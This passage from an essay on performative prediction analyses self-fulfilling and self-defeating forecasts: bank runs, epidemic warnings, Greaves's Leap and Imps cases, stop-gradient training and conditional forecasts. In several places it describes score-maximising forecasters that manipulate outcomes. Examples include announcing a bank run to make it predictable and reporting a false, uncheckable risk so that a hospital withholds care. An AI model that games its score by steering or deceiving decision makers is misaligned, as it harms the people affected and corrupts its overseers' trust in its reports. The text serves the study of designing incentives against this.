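Luck matters too if the program sees only whether a run happened. With a step size of 0.1, a forecast of 0.61 becomes 0.688 after a run and 0.488 otherwise, so a single outcome can put it on either side of the threshold. Even a program that has settled at 0.1 can leave if four runs happen in a row. Its forecast would rise to 0.28, 0.424, 0.539 and then 0.631, where the average correction is towards 0.9. The chance of this sequence is only about 1 in 220, but a program that keeps training with steps of that size will have many chances to cross the threshold. If the steps shrink over time, crossing becomes less and less likely.

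A forecaster can be accurate without settling on one forecast. Treutlein and Hudson measure a learner's regret by comparing its score with that of a rival who knows the probability that each of the learner's forecasts has produced. They show that, under certain technical assumptions, the average regret vanishes exactly when the average error does, and they note that the forecasts may still move between fixed points. If the newspaper printed 0.1 one week and 0.9 the next, both forecasts would be accurate and its regret would be zero, although the bank's prospects would be very different in the two weeks.

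### What a score maximiser would announce

A forecaster that gets credit for its influence does have a preference. The expected scores below are for the quadratic rule.

| Forecast | Chance of a run | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.031 | 0.082 | −0.078 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.090 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | −0.240 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | −0.090 |
| 1 | 0.946 | −0.054 |

The highest-scoring forecast is 1. The newspaper would announce that a run was certain, and the true chance of one would then be 0.946. No forecast can bring the chance of a run much below 0.081, but an alarming one can bring the chance of no run down to 0.054. The score maximiser therefore chooses a forecast that makes a run likely, because the outcome is then easier to predict. The score does not include depositors' lost savings. The best reassuring forecast is 0.031, which scores lower.

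One might require the forecaster to be accurate but let it choose among the accurate forecasts by their expected score. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that it would never choose a fixed point that lies between two others. The expected score of an accurate forecast, G(p), is strictly convex (its graph bends upwards), so G(0.6) is always lower than G(0.1), G(0.9) or both. Here 0.1 and 0.9 tie under both the quadratic and logarithmic scores, because these rules treat the two outcomes symmetrically.

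An asymmetric rule breaks the tie. The exponential rule with G(p) = e^(25p), which nearly eliminated the critic's error, does almost as well here. The score maximiser reports about 0.944, and the chance of a run is about 0.925. Under the mirror-image rule, with G(p) = e^(25(1 − p)), the forecaster reports 0.08 and the chance is about 0.093. Both rules are strictly proper and keep the error below two percentage points, but an editor who chose between them as equally good ways to reward accuracy would also be choosing whether a run was likely.

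### The leap

Greaves's Leap case is an extreme example of this freedom. A man is about to jump across a chasm. Confidence helps him, and if his credence that he will succeed is x, his chance of success is also x. The response function is therefore f(p) = p, whose graph is the diagonal, so every credence is self-consistent.

If the jumper cared only about accuracy and took the effect of his confidence into account, he would value each credence x at S(x, x), which is −x(1 − x) under the quadratic score. This is −0.25 at a credence of 1/2 and rises to 0 at credences of 0 and 1. He would do best to be certain of either success or failure, and accuracy would give him no reason to prefer success. An evidential theorist who valued only accuracy would give him the same advice. Under any strictly proper rule, a credence between 0 and 1 scores worse than at least one of the two certainties.

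A stop-gradient learner that works with f(p) itself stays wherever it starts, because the correction 2(f(p) − p) is zero everywhere. The slope of f is exactly 1, so a small disturbance neither grows nor shrinks, and the learner stays at its new forecast.

If a program learns from successes and failures, its forecast also stays the same on average, but each outcome still shifts it. With a step size of 0.1, the uncertainty p(1 − p) falls by 4 per cent per step on average, and a forecast of 0 or 1 never changes. A program that starts at 0.3 will therefore approach certainty of success with probability 0.3 and certainty of failure with probability 0.7. Either way, it approaches a forecast that a score maximiser would choose, although its training did not reward it for moving there. If the steps shrank fast enough, the forecast could stop somewhere in between.

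### Choosing among accurate forecasts

Arntzenius thinks that an ideally rational person should prefer some equilibria to others, because it would be unfortunate for her to end deliberation in one equilibrium when another had higher utility. He therefore adds the requirement that she always be in an equilibrium with utility at least as high as any other's. Since she is never out of equilibrium, he no longer needs the gradual process to describe her, but he keeps it as a way to see that equilibria exist.

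If she values only accuracy, the requirement rules out 0.6 in the bank case and leaves 0.1 and 0.9 tied. In the Leap case, it leaves only the forecasts of 0 and 1.

Greaves replies with an example about a bank balance. If someone believed she had a lot of money in the bank, she would expect a better future than she does now, but that gives her no reason to believe it. Similarly, the utility of each equilibrium is calculated from the beliefs a person has when she is in it. A higher utility means that things look better to someone with those beliefs, which doesn't make the beliefs more reasonable.

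The reply is convincing when the credence doesn't influence the facts. Suppose the newspaper seals its forecast of the run, and the curve arises only because depositors have predicted it. A forecaster at 0.9 might wish she were at 0.1, since that would be better news for the bank. A causal decision theorist doesn't choose acts for their value as news, so it would be odd for her to choose equilibria that way.

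Unlike changing a bank balance, changing a published forecast from 0.9 to 0.1 would lower the chance of a run. The jumper's confidence likewise helps him get across. But a causal theorist who counts this influence has no reason to consider only the fixed points. She would compare all forecasts, and if she cared only about the quadratic score, she would forecast a run with certainty. Arntzenius's requirement is therefore hard to defend for forecasters on causal grounds alone. If the forecast is only evidence, a causal theorist should ignore the comparison between fixed points, and if it is a cause, the best forecast is usually not a fixed point. To restrict her choice to fixed points, she needs some other reason to want her forecast to be true.

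The essay *FixDT* makes truth a separate requirement that comes first. The name, which comes from the researcher Scott Garrabrant, stands for fixed-point decision theory. An agent of this kind does not begin with probabilities. It begins with a map from each set of probabilities it might adopt to the probabilities that would then be correct, which is a response function. It has to obey two rules:

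- it may settle only on a fixed point of the map;
- among the fixed points, it must choose the one with the highest expected utility.

Utility can include anything the agent values. A newspaper that followed these rules and wanted the bank to survive would print 0.1. The jumper would be certain of success if he wanted to live. Neither would have to say anything false, and neither would use the scoring rule to choose among true statements. Greaves's objection has little force here, because the newspaper chooses 0.1 for its effect on depositors.

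*FixDT* extends this idea to ordinary action. If a robot's motor turns on whenever the robot believes strongly enough that it will, the robot can act by choosing which self-fulfilling belief to have. The essay compares this with a magical railway platform that only believers can reach. An agent that started with a fixed set of probabilities would reach the platform only if it happened to believe in it, but an agent that starts with the map from beliefs to outcomes can see that either belief would come true and choose between them.

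But someone has to decide what counts as useful. Arntzenius raises a related problem about games, where the equilibrium with the highest expected utility for one player may be poor for the others. Depositors would want the newspaper to choose 0.1, while an investor who had bet on the bank's collapse would want 0.9. Either forecast would be accurate, but by choosing one, the newspaper influences what happens to the bank.

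### What a forecaster can learn about its choices

*FixDT* also acknowledges a difficulty with its proposal. An agent can choose the best fixed point only if it knows which ones exist, and it may be unable to learn this from experience.

Suppose a forecaster considers several hypotheses about the response function and gives more weight to those that would have moved its forecast towards what happened. One hypothesis is the true curve. Another is that the chance of a run is always (p + 0.9)/2, halfway between the forecast p and 0.9. Under that hypothesis, 0.9 is the only self-consistent forecast. If the forecaster has settled on 0.9, both hypotheses imply that the chance is 0.9, so no outcome can be evidence for one over the other. The forecaster could go on forecasting 0.9 for years without learning that 0.1 would have been equally accurate.

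The essay gives a more hopeful argument, as a sketch and not a proof, that a forecaster could learn where the attracting fixed points are. When the forecast is close to an attracting point, the true probability is usually closer still, so the outcomes favour hypotheses that push the forecast towards that point. Near a repelling point, they favour hypotheses that push it away. The essay also warns that the attracting points may be terrible and the repelling ones wonderful.

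Its example is a news network that follows both rules when it reports on failing banks. It reports as accurately as it can, and when several reports would be accurate, it chooses the one that leads to the fewest bank runs. Runs nevertheless become more common. The network's analysts discover that the forecast of runs is attracting and the forecast of no runs is repelling, because each week there are about 5 per cent more runs than the network forecasts. When honest reporters raise their forecasts to correct the error, the number of runs rises too.

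The executives then ask for forecasts 10 per cent below the honest figure. *FixDT* objects that the published numbers would no longer be probabilities in any useful sense, and that viewers who noticed the practice could add the 10 per cent back. The policy's success would depend on whether viewers reacted to the published number or to what they thought the network really believed.

According to a review published with the essay, being limited to attracting fixed points is not so bad. In the review's example, an agent watches two systems, one that its beliefs can control and one that behaves like a fair coin. If the controllable system responds so that the two extreme beliefs are attracting, the agent can learn from observation which system it controls and then choose the extreme it prefers. If the extremes are repelling, only one fixed point is left while the agent is unsure which system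 it controls, so it has nothing to choose.

How much harm the limitation does depends on the curve. It does none in the newspaper's case, because the forecast that depositors would want, 0.1, is attracting. But it rules out the forecast that the news network's viewers most need.

### Is it safer to have no preference?

A stop-gradient keeps training from favoring fixed points with higher expected scores. The correction is zero at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, even though 0.6 has a much lower expected score. Training moves away from 0.6 because of the slope there, and would do the same if 0.6 had the highest score of the three.

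Treutlein and Hudson consider this an advantage. If an AI system can influence what it predicts, they prefer that it have a stop-gradient, because it then reports what it believes and people can base decisions on its forecasts. It also does not use its choice of fixed point to pursue a goal such as making the world predictable, which people may not share. Which fixed point it reaches depends on where it starts and how it searches. Treutlein and Hudson conclude that such a system could be safer if there is only one fixed point and it is safe, or if a randomly chosen fixed point is likely to be safe.

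The bank example shows how much the outcome depends on those conditions. If the starting forecast is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, training ends at 0.1 with probability 0.6 and at 0.9 with probability 0.4. This is better for depositors than a score maximiser, which announces a run every time, but there is still a 40 per cent chance that the newspaper will end up accurately forecasting a run that it helps to cause.

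Starting points are not usually random, either. A system that learned from a year of panic, in which two thirds of similar banks had runs, might begin at 0.67, and further training would take it to 0.9. A system that began at 0.5 because it knew nothing would go to 0.1, but only because the threshold for this bank happens to be 0.6. For a bank with the mirror-image curve,

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.4)(p − 0.9),

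the threshold is 0.4, and the same system would go to 0.9. On that curve the score maximiser would forecast 0, and the chance of a run would be only 0.054. The forecaster with no preference would do far more harm than the one that wanted a high score.

So a stop-gradient doesn't always lead to the better outcome, and the safety claim is more plausible as one about what happens as forecasters become more capable. A more capable score maximiser finds more ways to make events predictable, some of which nobody may have thought to prevent. Stop-gradient training doesn't reward finding them. The remaining danger comes from the response function and the starting point, which people can at least study and sometimes change.

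One way to change them is to leave only one fixed point. Suppose a government guarantee works in 4 per cent of cases, and in those cases holds the chance of a run at 0.1 whatever the newspaper prints. The response function becomes 0.96f(p) + 0.004. This curve lies below the diagonal everywhere above 0.1, so 0.6 and 0.9 are no longer self-consistent, and training leads to 0.1 from any start. Training is slow around 0.75, where the curve comes within half a percentage point of the diagonal. Such a small guarantee is enough only because the original curve stays so close to the diagonal between 0.6 and 0.9. If depositors reacted more strongly, the guarantee would have to work more often.

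Developers can also reintroduce the preference by accident. Oesterheld and colleagues describe a search over training methods that keeps the one with the highest total score. Even if every program in the search uses a stop-gradient, the search compares scores on outcomes that the programs' own forecasts influenced. If the upper fixed point for the bank were 0.95 instead of 0.9, a program that settled there would have an expected score of −0.0475 per forecast, compared with −0.09 for one that settled at 0.1. Developers who kept the highest-scoring programs would then keep the ones that forecast, and helped to cause, the runs.

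## An epidemic warning that prevents the epidemic: no forecast is self-consistent

The bank's depositors reacted in a way that made three forecasts accurate. People can also react in a way that makes every forecast wrong. In *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij give the example of a Covid-19 forecast that policy makers act on. Let p be the forecast chance of a large outbreak. If p is above 1/2, the authorities impose social distancing and there is no outbreak. If p is 1/2 or less, they do nothing and there is one. The response function is

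f(p) = 1 if p ≤ 1/2, and f(p) = 0 if p > 1/2.

A forecast of 0.9 leads the authorities to prevent the outbreak, and a forecast of 0.1 lets it happen. Every forecast is wrong by at least one half. A forecast of exactly 1/2 has the smallest error and the highest quadratic score, −0.25, but an outbreak follows. A forecast of 0.51 would score −0.26 and prevent the outbreak, so a forecaster who cared only about the score would let the epidemic happen for a gain of 0.01. A forecaster who cared only about infections would publish 0.9 every season, and would be wrong each time as long as the authorities kept acting on the forecast.

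### Nothing to ratify, and nothing to mix

A causal reasoner who publishes her forecast takes into account its effect on the authorities, so she reports 1/2 if she wants the best score. Suppose instead that her forecast is sealed and the authorities have already decided whether to act, based on an accurate prediction of her number. If she is sure she will write 0.3, she concludes that they have done nothing and an outbreak is coming, so she would rather write 1. But once she is sure she will write 1, she concludes that they have acted and would rather write 0. Whatever number she is sure she will write, she would prefer a different one, so no forecast is ratifiable.

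Paul had no ratifiable act either, but his deliberation about the psychopath button could still end, because pressing and refraining looked equally good at a credence of 0.081. The forecaster's deliberation cannot end this way. Suppose she is equally likely to write 0 or 1. The chance of an outbreak is then 1/2, and either forecast has an expected score of −0.5. But writing 1/2 has an expected score of −0.25, so she leans towards it. As she becomes sure that she will write 1/2, an outbreak becomes certain, and 1 looks best again.

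Under a strictly proper scoring rule, if the forecaster believes the chance of an outbreak is q, her only best forecast is q. She is therefore never indifferent between two best forecasts, so no mixture of forecasts can be an equilibrium. Her deliberation could end only if she were certain of forecasting some q and the chance of an outbreak were then also q, but no q on this curve meets that condition.

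She can come close. If she is equally likely to write 0.50 or 0.51, 0.50 looks better by only 0.0001. Arntzenius's proof for finite numbers of acts implies that an equilibrium would exist if she had to write a whole percentage. She would write 0.50 with probability 0.505 and 0.51 with probability 0.495. The chance of an outbreak would then be 0.505, halfway between the two numbers, so they would be equally good. But whichever number she wrote would still be wrong by about one half.

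### The jump in the curve

The 1954 theorem does not apply here because f is not continuous. The graph runs along the top of the square as far as p = 1/2 and then drops to the bottom without touching the diagonal. Only a downward jump can skip every fixed point, because the graph has to get from above the diagonal to below it.

Some downward jumps still leave an accurate forecast. Suppose someone acts whenever the forecast is above a threshold t, and acting lowers the chance of the event from a to b. If a is at or below t, a forecast of a is accurate, because the person doesn't act on it. If b is above t, a forecast of b is accurate, because the person does act. No forecast is accurate if b ≤ t < a.

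*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) gives an example from intensive care. A hospital gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70 per cent. For one type of patient, the extra care lowers the risk from 90 per cent to 20 per cent. Because the threshold lies between the two risks, no forecast for these patients can be accurate. The score-maximising forecast is exactly 70 per cent, so they get no extra care and nine in ten die. If the hospital lowered its threshold to 10 per cent, a forecast of 20 per cent would be accurate and the patients would get the care.

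Such thresholds are common. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, cite evidence from public schools in Wisconsin, where students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff get extra help. The actual chance of graduating jumps at the cutoff. Harel (2026), in *Self-defeating and self-fulfilling reactivity*, notes that newspapers round poll results and that shoppers treat $39.99 very differently from $40. Harel concludes that the continuity assumption fails in many cases, and that one then has to check whether an accurate forecast exists.

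The larger the jump, the more this matters. If the curve jumps across the diagonal, at least one end of the jump is within half the jump's height of the diagonal. If rounding a poll shifts the result by one percentage point, for example, some forecast is still accurate to about half a point. The epidemic curve falls by the full height of the graph, so the smallest possible error is one half.

### A learner that hovers around one half

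Stop-gradient training moves the forecast towards 1 whenever it is at or below 1/2 and towards 0 whenever it is above. The forecast determines the outcome here, so the program learns the same thing from f(p) as from what happened. With a step size of 0.1 and a first forecast of 0.3, the next forecasts are 0.44, 0.552, 0.442, 0.553 and 0.443. They approach a permanent alternation between 4/9 and 5/9, with an outbreak after every forecast of 4/9 and none after 5/9.

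The program's average forecast is then 1/2, and outbreaks happen in half of the seasons. Judged by these two figures alone, the program would seem perfectly accurate, although each forecast is wrong by 5/9.

The averages would match on any other curve too. Each correction is 2α times the difference between outcome and forecast, where α is the step size, so the differences add up to the forecast's net change divided by 2α. Since the forecast stays between 0 and 1, its net change cannot exceed 1, and the average difference over T seasons is at most 1/(2αT). With a step size of 0.1, that is 0.005 after a thousand seasons. *Gradient Equilibrium in Online Learning* (2025) proves a general version of this result for training with constant steps, and points out that such training need not have low regret, which is the shortfall against the best single forecast in hindsight. Forecasting 1/2 every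 season would have scored −0.25 on the same outcomes, while the program scores about −0.31.

Smaller steps reduce the regret. With a step size of 0.01, the program alternates between about 0.495 and 0.505, and its score is about −0.255. If the steps shrink towards zero, the forecasts approach 1/2 and the regret vanishes, but each forecast's error approaches 1/2.

A random mixture of forecasts is stable if no single forecast would have a lower expected loss on the outcomes that the mixture brings about. An equal mixture of 0.495 and 0.505 is nearly stable. It leads to an outbreak half the time, and the best single forecast for those outcomes, 1/2, is barely better. Farina and Perdomo prove that any learner whose average regret goes to zero produces a stable mixture, whatever the response function. To use this mixture, a forecaster picks one of the learner's past forecasts at random and publishes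 it.

This is a much weaker condition than ratifiability. It pools the outcomes of all the forecasts and compares the mixture with one alternative for the whole pool. Someone who knew that the forecast drawn was 0.495 would expect an outbreak and switch the forecast to 1.

### Smoothing the reaction

Authorities who became gradually more likely to act would give the forecaster something accurate to publish. Suppose that

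f(p) = 1/(1 + exp(k(p − 1/2))),

where k measures how abruptly they react. If k is 10, a forecast of 0.4 leaves a 0.73 chance of an outbreak and a forecast of 0.6 leaves a 0.27 chance. If k is 100, forecasts of 0.48 and 0.52 are enough to produce chances of 0.88 and 0.12.

This curve decreases everywhere and crosses the diagonal once, at 1/2, where its slope is −k/4. The slope conditions from the bank example imply that full retraining no longer settles there once k exceeds 4. Gradient training still settles there from nearby starting points if its step size is below 4/(4 + k).

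| k | Slope at 1/2 | Full retraining | Step size must be below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.5 | settles at 1/2 | 0.667 |
| 6 | −1.5 | alternates between 0.07 and 0.93 | 0.4 |
| 10 | −2.5 | alternates between 0.007 and 0.993 | 0.286 |
| 100 | −25 | alternates between almost 0 and almost 1 | 0.038 |

The forecast of 1/2 is self-consistent however large k is, but it gets harder to learn as k grows. If the program is trained only on outcomes, each outcome moves the forecast by about α, and when k is large, a small change in the forecast greatly changes the chance of an outbreak.

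Farina and Perdomo's *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) connects the smoothed curve with the mixtures. If the forecast's influence is weak enough, and the mixture meets a slightly stronger condition than the one above, one can replace the mixture with its average, which is then a stable forecast. For the quadratic score and this curve, the influence is weak enough if k is at most 4. Their procedure also needs few trials, which matters when each can take a whole season.

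The authorities could restore a fixed point without smoothing by tossing a coin to decide whether to act when the forecast is exactly 1/2, which would make the chance of an outbreak at that forecast 1/2. This works because randomness in the authorities' reaction changes the curve, which the forecaster's own indecision cannot do. But if a learner saw only outcomes, the first one would push its forecast away from 1/2. With either smoothing or the coin toss, there would still be an outbreak in half of all seasons on average when the forecast is accurate.

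### Accuracy by a weaker standard

Perdomo shows that accurate prediction is always achievable if we relax the standard and let the forecaster randomise. His standard uses a collection of tests. Each test c assigns a weight c(x, p) to every case, depending on the known facts x and the forecast p. Write y for the outcome, 1 or 0. The forecaster passes if the average of

c(x, p)(y − p)

is within a small tolerance of zero for every test in the collection.

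If the only test gives every case a weight of 1, the forecaster only has to match the overall frequency. This is the same as self-consistency if the forecaster always publishes the same number, but much easier than self-consistency if the number varies, as the program alternating between 4/9 and 5/9 showed. Further tests can give extra weight to high forecasts or to forecasts for one region, so that errors in different groups of cases cannot cancel. If the collection contains every bounded test, the forecast has to equal the true chance in every case.

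Perdomo's method works in rounds and doesn't require knowing the response function. It can use any forecasting algorithm that passes the tests in the long run against an opponent who sees each forecast before choosing the outcome, because such an opponent is at least as hard to forecast as any public reaction. After n rounds have produced n forecasting rules, the forecaster picks one of them at random for each new case. The remaining average error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

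One suitable algorithm comes from defensive forecasting, which Vovk, Takemura and Shafer introduced in 2005. According to *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026), this research responded to Schervish's 1985 result that no algorithm can guarantee calibration in the classical sense. Forecasts are calibrated when they match observed frequencies, so that, for example, it rains after 70 per cent of the forecasts that give rain a probability of 0.7. Perdomo and Recht's *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (2025) describes the approach as choosing predictions to correct past errors, without thinking of the predictions as having anything to do with the future.

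For each number it might forecast next, the algorithm adds up its past errors y − p, giving more weight to past cases that the tests treat as similar. If the total is zero or more at a forecast of 1, it forecasts 1. Otherwise, if the total is zero or less at a forecast of 0, it forecasts 0. If neither condition holds, it searches for a forecast at which the total is zero. The new error then cannot reinforce the old ones, whatever happens next. The accumulated error grows only like the square root of the number of rounds, so the average error per round goes to zero.

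On the epidemic curve, when the only test has weight 1, the algorithm forecasts 1, 0, 1, 0, ... These forecasts match the frequency of outbreaks on average, but each one is completely wrong. With a second test of weight p, the forecasts begin 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0.5, 0.86, 0.26, 0.60, 0.29 and slowly approach 1/2.

A forecaster who passes both tests also passes a test with weight p − 1/2. On this curve, forecasts below 1/2 are always too low and forecasts above 1/2 are always too high, so the product (p − 1/2)(y − p) is never positive. Its average can be close to zero, as the test requires, only if nearly all the forecasts are close to 1/2, and such forecasts give the public almost no information.

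The guarantee for this algorithm covers tests whose weights vary continuously with the forecast. Such tests give nearly the same weight to forecasts of 0.499 and 0.501. A test that counted only forecasts up to 1/2 would reveal the error immediately, because an outbreak follows every one of them. The authorities use this same cutoff to decide whether to act, so the continuous tests miss the difference that matters most to them.

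Perdomo's own objection comes from his case of forecasts that pass the tests but explain none of the variation in outcomes. The chance of the event is p + 0.01 when the forecast p is at most 1/2 and p − 0.01 when it is higher, so no single forecast is self-consistent. An equal mixture of 1/2 and a number just above it can come as close as one likes to passing every continuous test, but its expected squared error is about 0.25. A forecast of 0 or 1 would have an expected squared error of only 0.01. The tests never lead the forecaster to 0 or 1, because they compare forecasts only with the outcomes that those forecasts produced.

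He concludes that a good predictor in such a setting has to steer outcomes as well as match them. This is sound advice on his curve if predictability is the only goal. But forecasts of 0 and 1 are equally good by that measure, and they lead to opposite outcomes. A forecaster rewarded for steering would also have the incentive that a stop-gradient removes. On the epidemic curve, steering would not reduce the expected squared error, because no forecast gets it below 0.25.

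### Forecasting what each action would lead to

Boeken and colleagues keep the strict standard but have the forecaster give two probabilities, one for an outbreak if the authorities do nothing and one for an outbreak if they impose distancing. In the example, the correct probabilities are 1 and 0. The authorities choose the action with the lower probability, so they impose distancing and there is no outbreak. Both forecasts are correct, even though the warning prevented the epidemic. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change similarly predicts temperatures for several emissions scenarios.

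As with the critic's forecasts for each level of ticket sales, this works if the action is the only route from the forecast to the outcome and no hidden factor affects both. A causal diagram records what might affect what. Boeken and colleagues prove that a correct conditional forecast exists for every mechanism that fits the diagram if and only if the diagram meets this condition.

If another route exists, some mechanism along it makes every forecast wrong. For example, frightened people might stay at home without any official order whenever the forecast for inaction is above 1/2. That forecast would defeat itself as the original warning did. The forecaster could add people's behaviour to the conditions, but she would have to know about every such route. Boeken and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption may be hard to justify in practice.

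### The incentive that remains

Even when correct conditional forecasts exist, a forecaster who wants a high score may not report them. Suppose the hospital in Hudson's example asks for the risk of death with and without extra care, and the correct answers are 0.2 and 0.9. If the forecaster reports these, the hospital gives the care and her expected quadratic score is −0.16. If she reports 0.95 with care and 0.9 without, the hospital withholds the care, the patient dies with probability 0.9, and her expected score rises to −0.09. Nobody can check the false 0.95, because no such patient gets the extra care.

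Sometimes the forecast for the action taken is also false. Boeken and colleagues construct mechanisms in which correct forecasts lead to an action with unpredictable results, while one particular false forecast leads to an action whose results are easier to predict. They use these mechanisms to prove that ordinary scoring rules cannot, in general, reward correct conditional forecasts.

A stop-gradient removes the reward for leading the hospital to the easier case, but it cannot correct a forecast that nobody tests. A program that started with 0.95 for care and 0.9 for no care would stay there, because the hospital would never give the care and the program would get no data on its effect. Boeken and colleagues show that if every action has some chance of being chosen whatever the forecast, one round of fitting to the outcomes is enough to get every conditional forecast right. To rely on this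 result, the hospital would sometimes have to withhold care that it believed would help.

They also offer two ways to change the payment. One is to pay the forecaster according to how well things turn out for the decision maker, plus a bonus for accuracy that is too small to make a worse action worthwhile. This requires the decision maker to state how good each outcome is. The other is to base the payment only on the size of the error. Under the quadratic score, the forecaster profits from easy cases through the uncertainty term, q(1 − q). If the hospital treats many similar patients, it can estimate that term from their outcomes and remove it. A single epidemic would provide no data for such an estimate.

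Hudson removes the same advantage by using two forecasters and rewarding each with its own score minus the other's. A case that is easier to predict raises both scores equally, so neither forecaster gains by bringing it about. Suppose both report 0.95 with care, and that for each treatment the hospital believes the more favourable forecast. If one of them switches to the true probability, 0.2, the hospital gives the care, and the honest forecaster's expected score is 0.5625 higher than the other's. It is therefore not an equilibrium for both to report 0.95. Hudson proves that in every equilibrium the decision maker takes the best action, provided that both forecasters know the true probabilities.

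Hudson tested this in a small simulated environment with eight actions and eight outcomes. Without an intervention, training that rewarded models for influencing the decision made them less accurate overall, and the decision maker's results stopped improving. Competition prevented this. Hudson then compared three ways of retraining models that had already learned to manipulate the decision. Competition against an exact copy worked about as well as cutting off the gradient through the decision, because the two make almost the same corrections. Competition between two slightly different predictions from one model reduced the manipulation faster and further. Hudson suggests that when the predictions differ, the more accurate competitor gains if the decision maker chooses the action they disagree about, so training favors bringing neglected actions back into use.

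## The garden of imps: giving up one true belief to make ten others accurate

The forecaster at Hudson's hospital could gain from a false statement about a treatment that nobody would then give. In Greaves's Imps case, Emily could gain from a false belief about something in plain view. She is walking through the Garden of Epistemic Imps, and a child is playing on the grass in front of her. Ten more children are in a summerhouse, and each may come out to play in a minute. They can read Emily's mind, and each will come out with probability 1 − 0.5x, where x is her credence that there is a child in front of her. Emily has to settle on eleven credences, one for the visible child and one for each of the others.

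If she is certain of the visible child, each hidden child comes out with chance 1/2, and her best credence in each is 1/2. If she is certain that the grass is empty, all ten will come out, and she can be certain of that too. We can compare the two cases by adding up the expected quadratic penalties for all eleven credences. In the first case, the penalty is 0 for the visible child and 0.25 for each of the others, or 2.5 in total. In the second, it is 1 for the visible child and 0 for the others, or 1 in total.

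Intermediate credences don't help. If Emily has credence x in the visible child and matches the chances of the other ten, her expected cost is

(1 − x)² + 10 × 0.5x(1 − 0.5x) = 1 + 3x − 1.5x²,

which rises all the way from 1 at x = 0 to 2.5 at x = 1. Philosophers call this an epistemic bribe, since Emily gains accuracy overall by believing something that she can see is false.

The size of the bribe depends on the number of hidden children and the scoring rule. With four hidden children, every value of x has an expected penalty of exactly 1. With fewer than four, honesty has the lowest penalty. The logarithmic score rules out complete denial because it gives an infinite penalty for a credence of 0 in a truth. But with ten hidden children, Emily would still do best with a credence of only about 0.06 that there is a child in front of her. Her expected penalty would be about 4.2, compared with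 6.9 for honesty. Konek and Levinstein point out that for any measure of accuracy, someone could construct a case in which taking the bribe lowers the expected total penalty.

### Three theories that accept the bribe

An evidential reasoner conditions on having credence x, which makes the probability that each hidden child comes out 1 − 0.5x. Her loss therefore follows the curve above, and she chooses denial.

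A causal reasoner reaches the same answer, because Emily's belief causes the children to come out. She cannot affect the rule by which they decide, so the reasoner holds it fixed. Under that rule, a credence of 0 in the visible child would cause all ten to appear, and the losses are again those on the curve.

Deliberation in the style of Skyrms and Arntzenius changes nothing here. It made a difference to Paul and Dave because becoming surer of a choice gave them evidence about something they could not affect. Emily already knows the children's rule, so becoming surer of what she will believe gives her no new evidence about it. Denial has the highest causal value at every stage, so the only deliberational equilibrium is certainty that she will deny the child.

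### How stop-gradient training refuses it

Suppose a program makes the same eleven forecasts and the children respond to its forecast x for the visible child. Under the quadratic score with a stop-gradient, the slope for x is 2(1 − x), and the slope for a forecast y about a hidden child is 2(1 − 0.5x − y). The first slope is zero only at x = 1, and the second is then zero only at y = 1/2, so the honest forecast is the only fixed point.

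The table follows a program that starts from complete denial and trains with a step size of 0.25.

| Corrections | Forecast for the visible child | Forecast for each hidden child | Chance that each comes out | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 | 2.75 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.875 | 0.625 | 3.03 |
| 3 | 0.875 | 0.75 | 0.563 | 2.83 |
| 4 | 0.938 | 0.656 | 0.531 | 2.65 |

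Further corrections bring the loss to 2.5. Each correction would have lowered the loss if the hidden children's chances had stayed the same. But those chances change with the forecast, so the program ends training with a higher loss than it started with.

If the program got credit for its influence, the slope for x would have an extra term, −5(2y − 1) when all ten hidden children have the same forecast y. At complete denial the slope would be 2 − 5 = −3, so the program would stay at 0. At the honest forecast y is 1/2, so the extra term vanishes and a program that started exactly there would receive no correction. In practice it would not stay there for long, because if its forecast for the visible child slipped to 0.99, small corrections would carry it all the way to denial.

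### Embezzlement

Greaves pairs Imps with a case in which the belief is only evidence, not a cause. Charlie has conclusive evidence that a colleague has embezzled money. The colleague, who predicts Charlie's beliefs very reliably, had access to some files before she read them. If he predicted that her credence in his guilt would be x, there was a chance x that he scrambled the files, tossing a coin for each statement to decide whether to replace it with its negation. Suppose the files contain ten statements. Each is true if he left the files alone, and has probability 1/2 if he scrambled them.

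If Charlie has credence x in her colleague's guilt, and we treat his predictions as perfect, each statement therefore has probability (1 − x) + 0.5x = 1 − 0.5x. The formula and the losses are the same as for the hidden children. An evidential reasoner in Charlie's position denies her colleague's guilt, since believing him innocent would be good evidence that the files are intact.

A causal reasoner would not give up the true belief, because the colleague has already scrambled the files or left them alone. Suppose Charlie thinks it 40 per cent likely that he scrambled them. With that figure held fixed, doubting his guilt would make her less accurate about him and no more accurate about the files, so she does best with a credence of 1 in his guilt and 0.8 in each statement. She should be certain of his guilt whatever figure she starts from. If she goes on deliberating, she realises that he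 will have foreseen her certainty and scrambled the files, so her credence in each statement falls to 0.5. Certainty of his guilt, with a credence of 0.5 in each statement, is the only deliberational equilibrium and the only fixed point.

The stop-gradient forecaster gives this answer in both cases, while the causal reasoner gives it only in Charlie's. They disagreed in the same way over the critic's sealed and published forecasts, but there their answers never differed by more than ten percentage points. In the garden they disagree about whether there is a child on the grass, which the forecast does not influence.

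### Judging the belief by its fit

Konek and Levinstein agree that denial is the best act for someone who cares only about accuracy, but they don't think it is a rational belief. They use two formulas to express the difference between judging acts by their effects and judging beliefs by how well they fit the world.

Let c(w) be Emily's present probability for a possible world w, and let c(w‖A) be the probability she thinks w would have if she performed act A. The value of the act at w is

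[c(w‖A)/c(w)] × u(w),

where u(w) is how much she likes that world. The fraction measures how far the act would help to bring w about. The value of a state of belief at w is simply its accuracy there. In both cases, Emily estimates the value by averaging over worlds, weighted by c(w). For an act, c(w) cancels and leaves the average that causal decision theorists use. For a state of belief there is nothing to cancel, so the estimate ignores whatever adopting the belief would cause.

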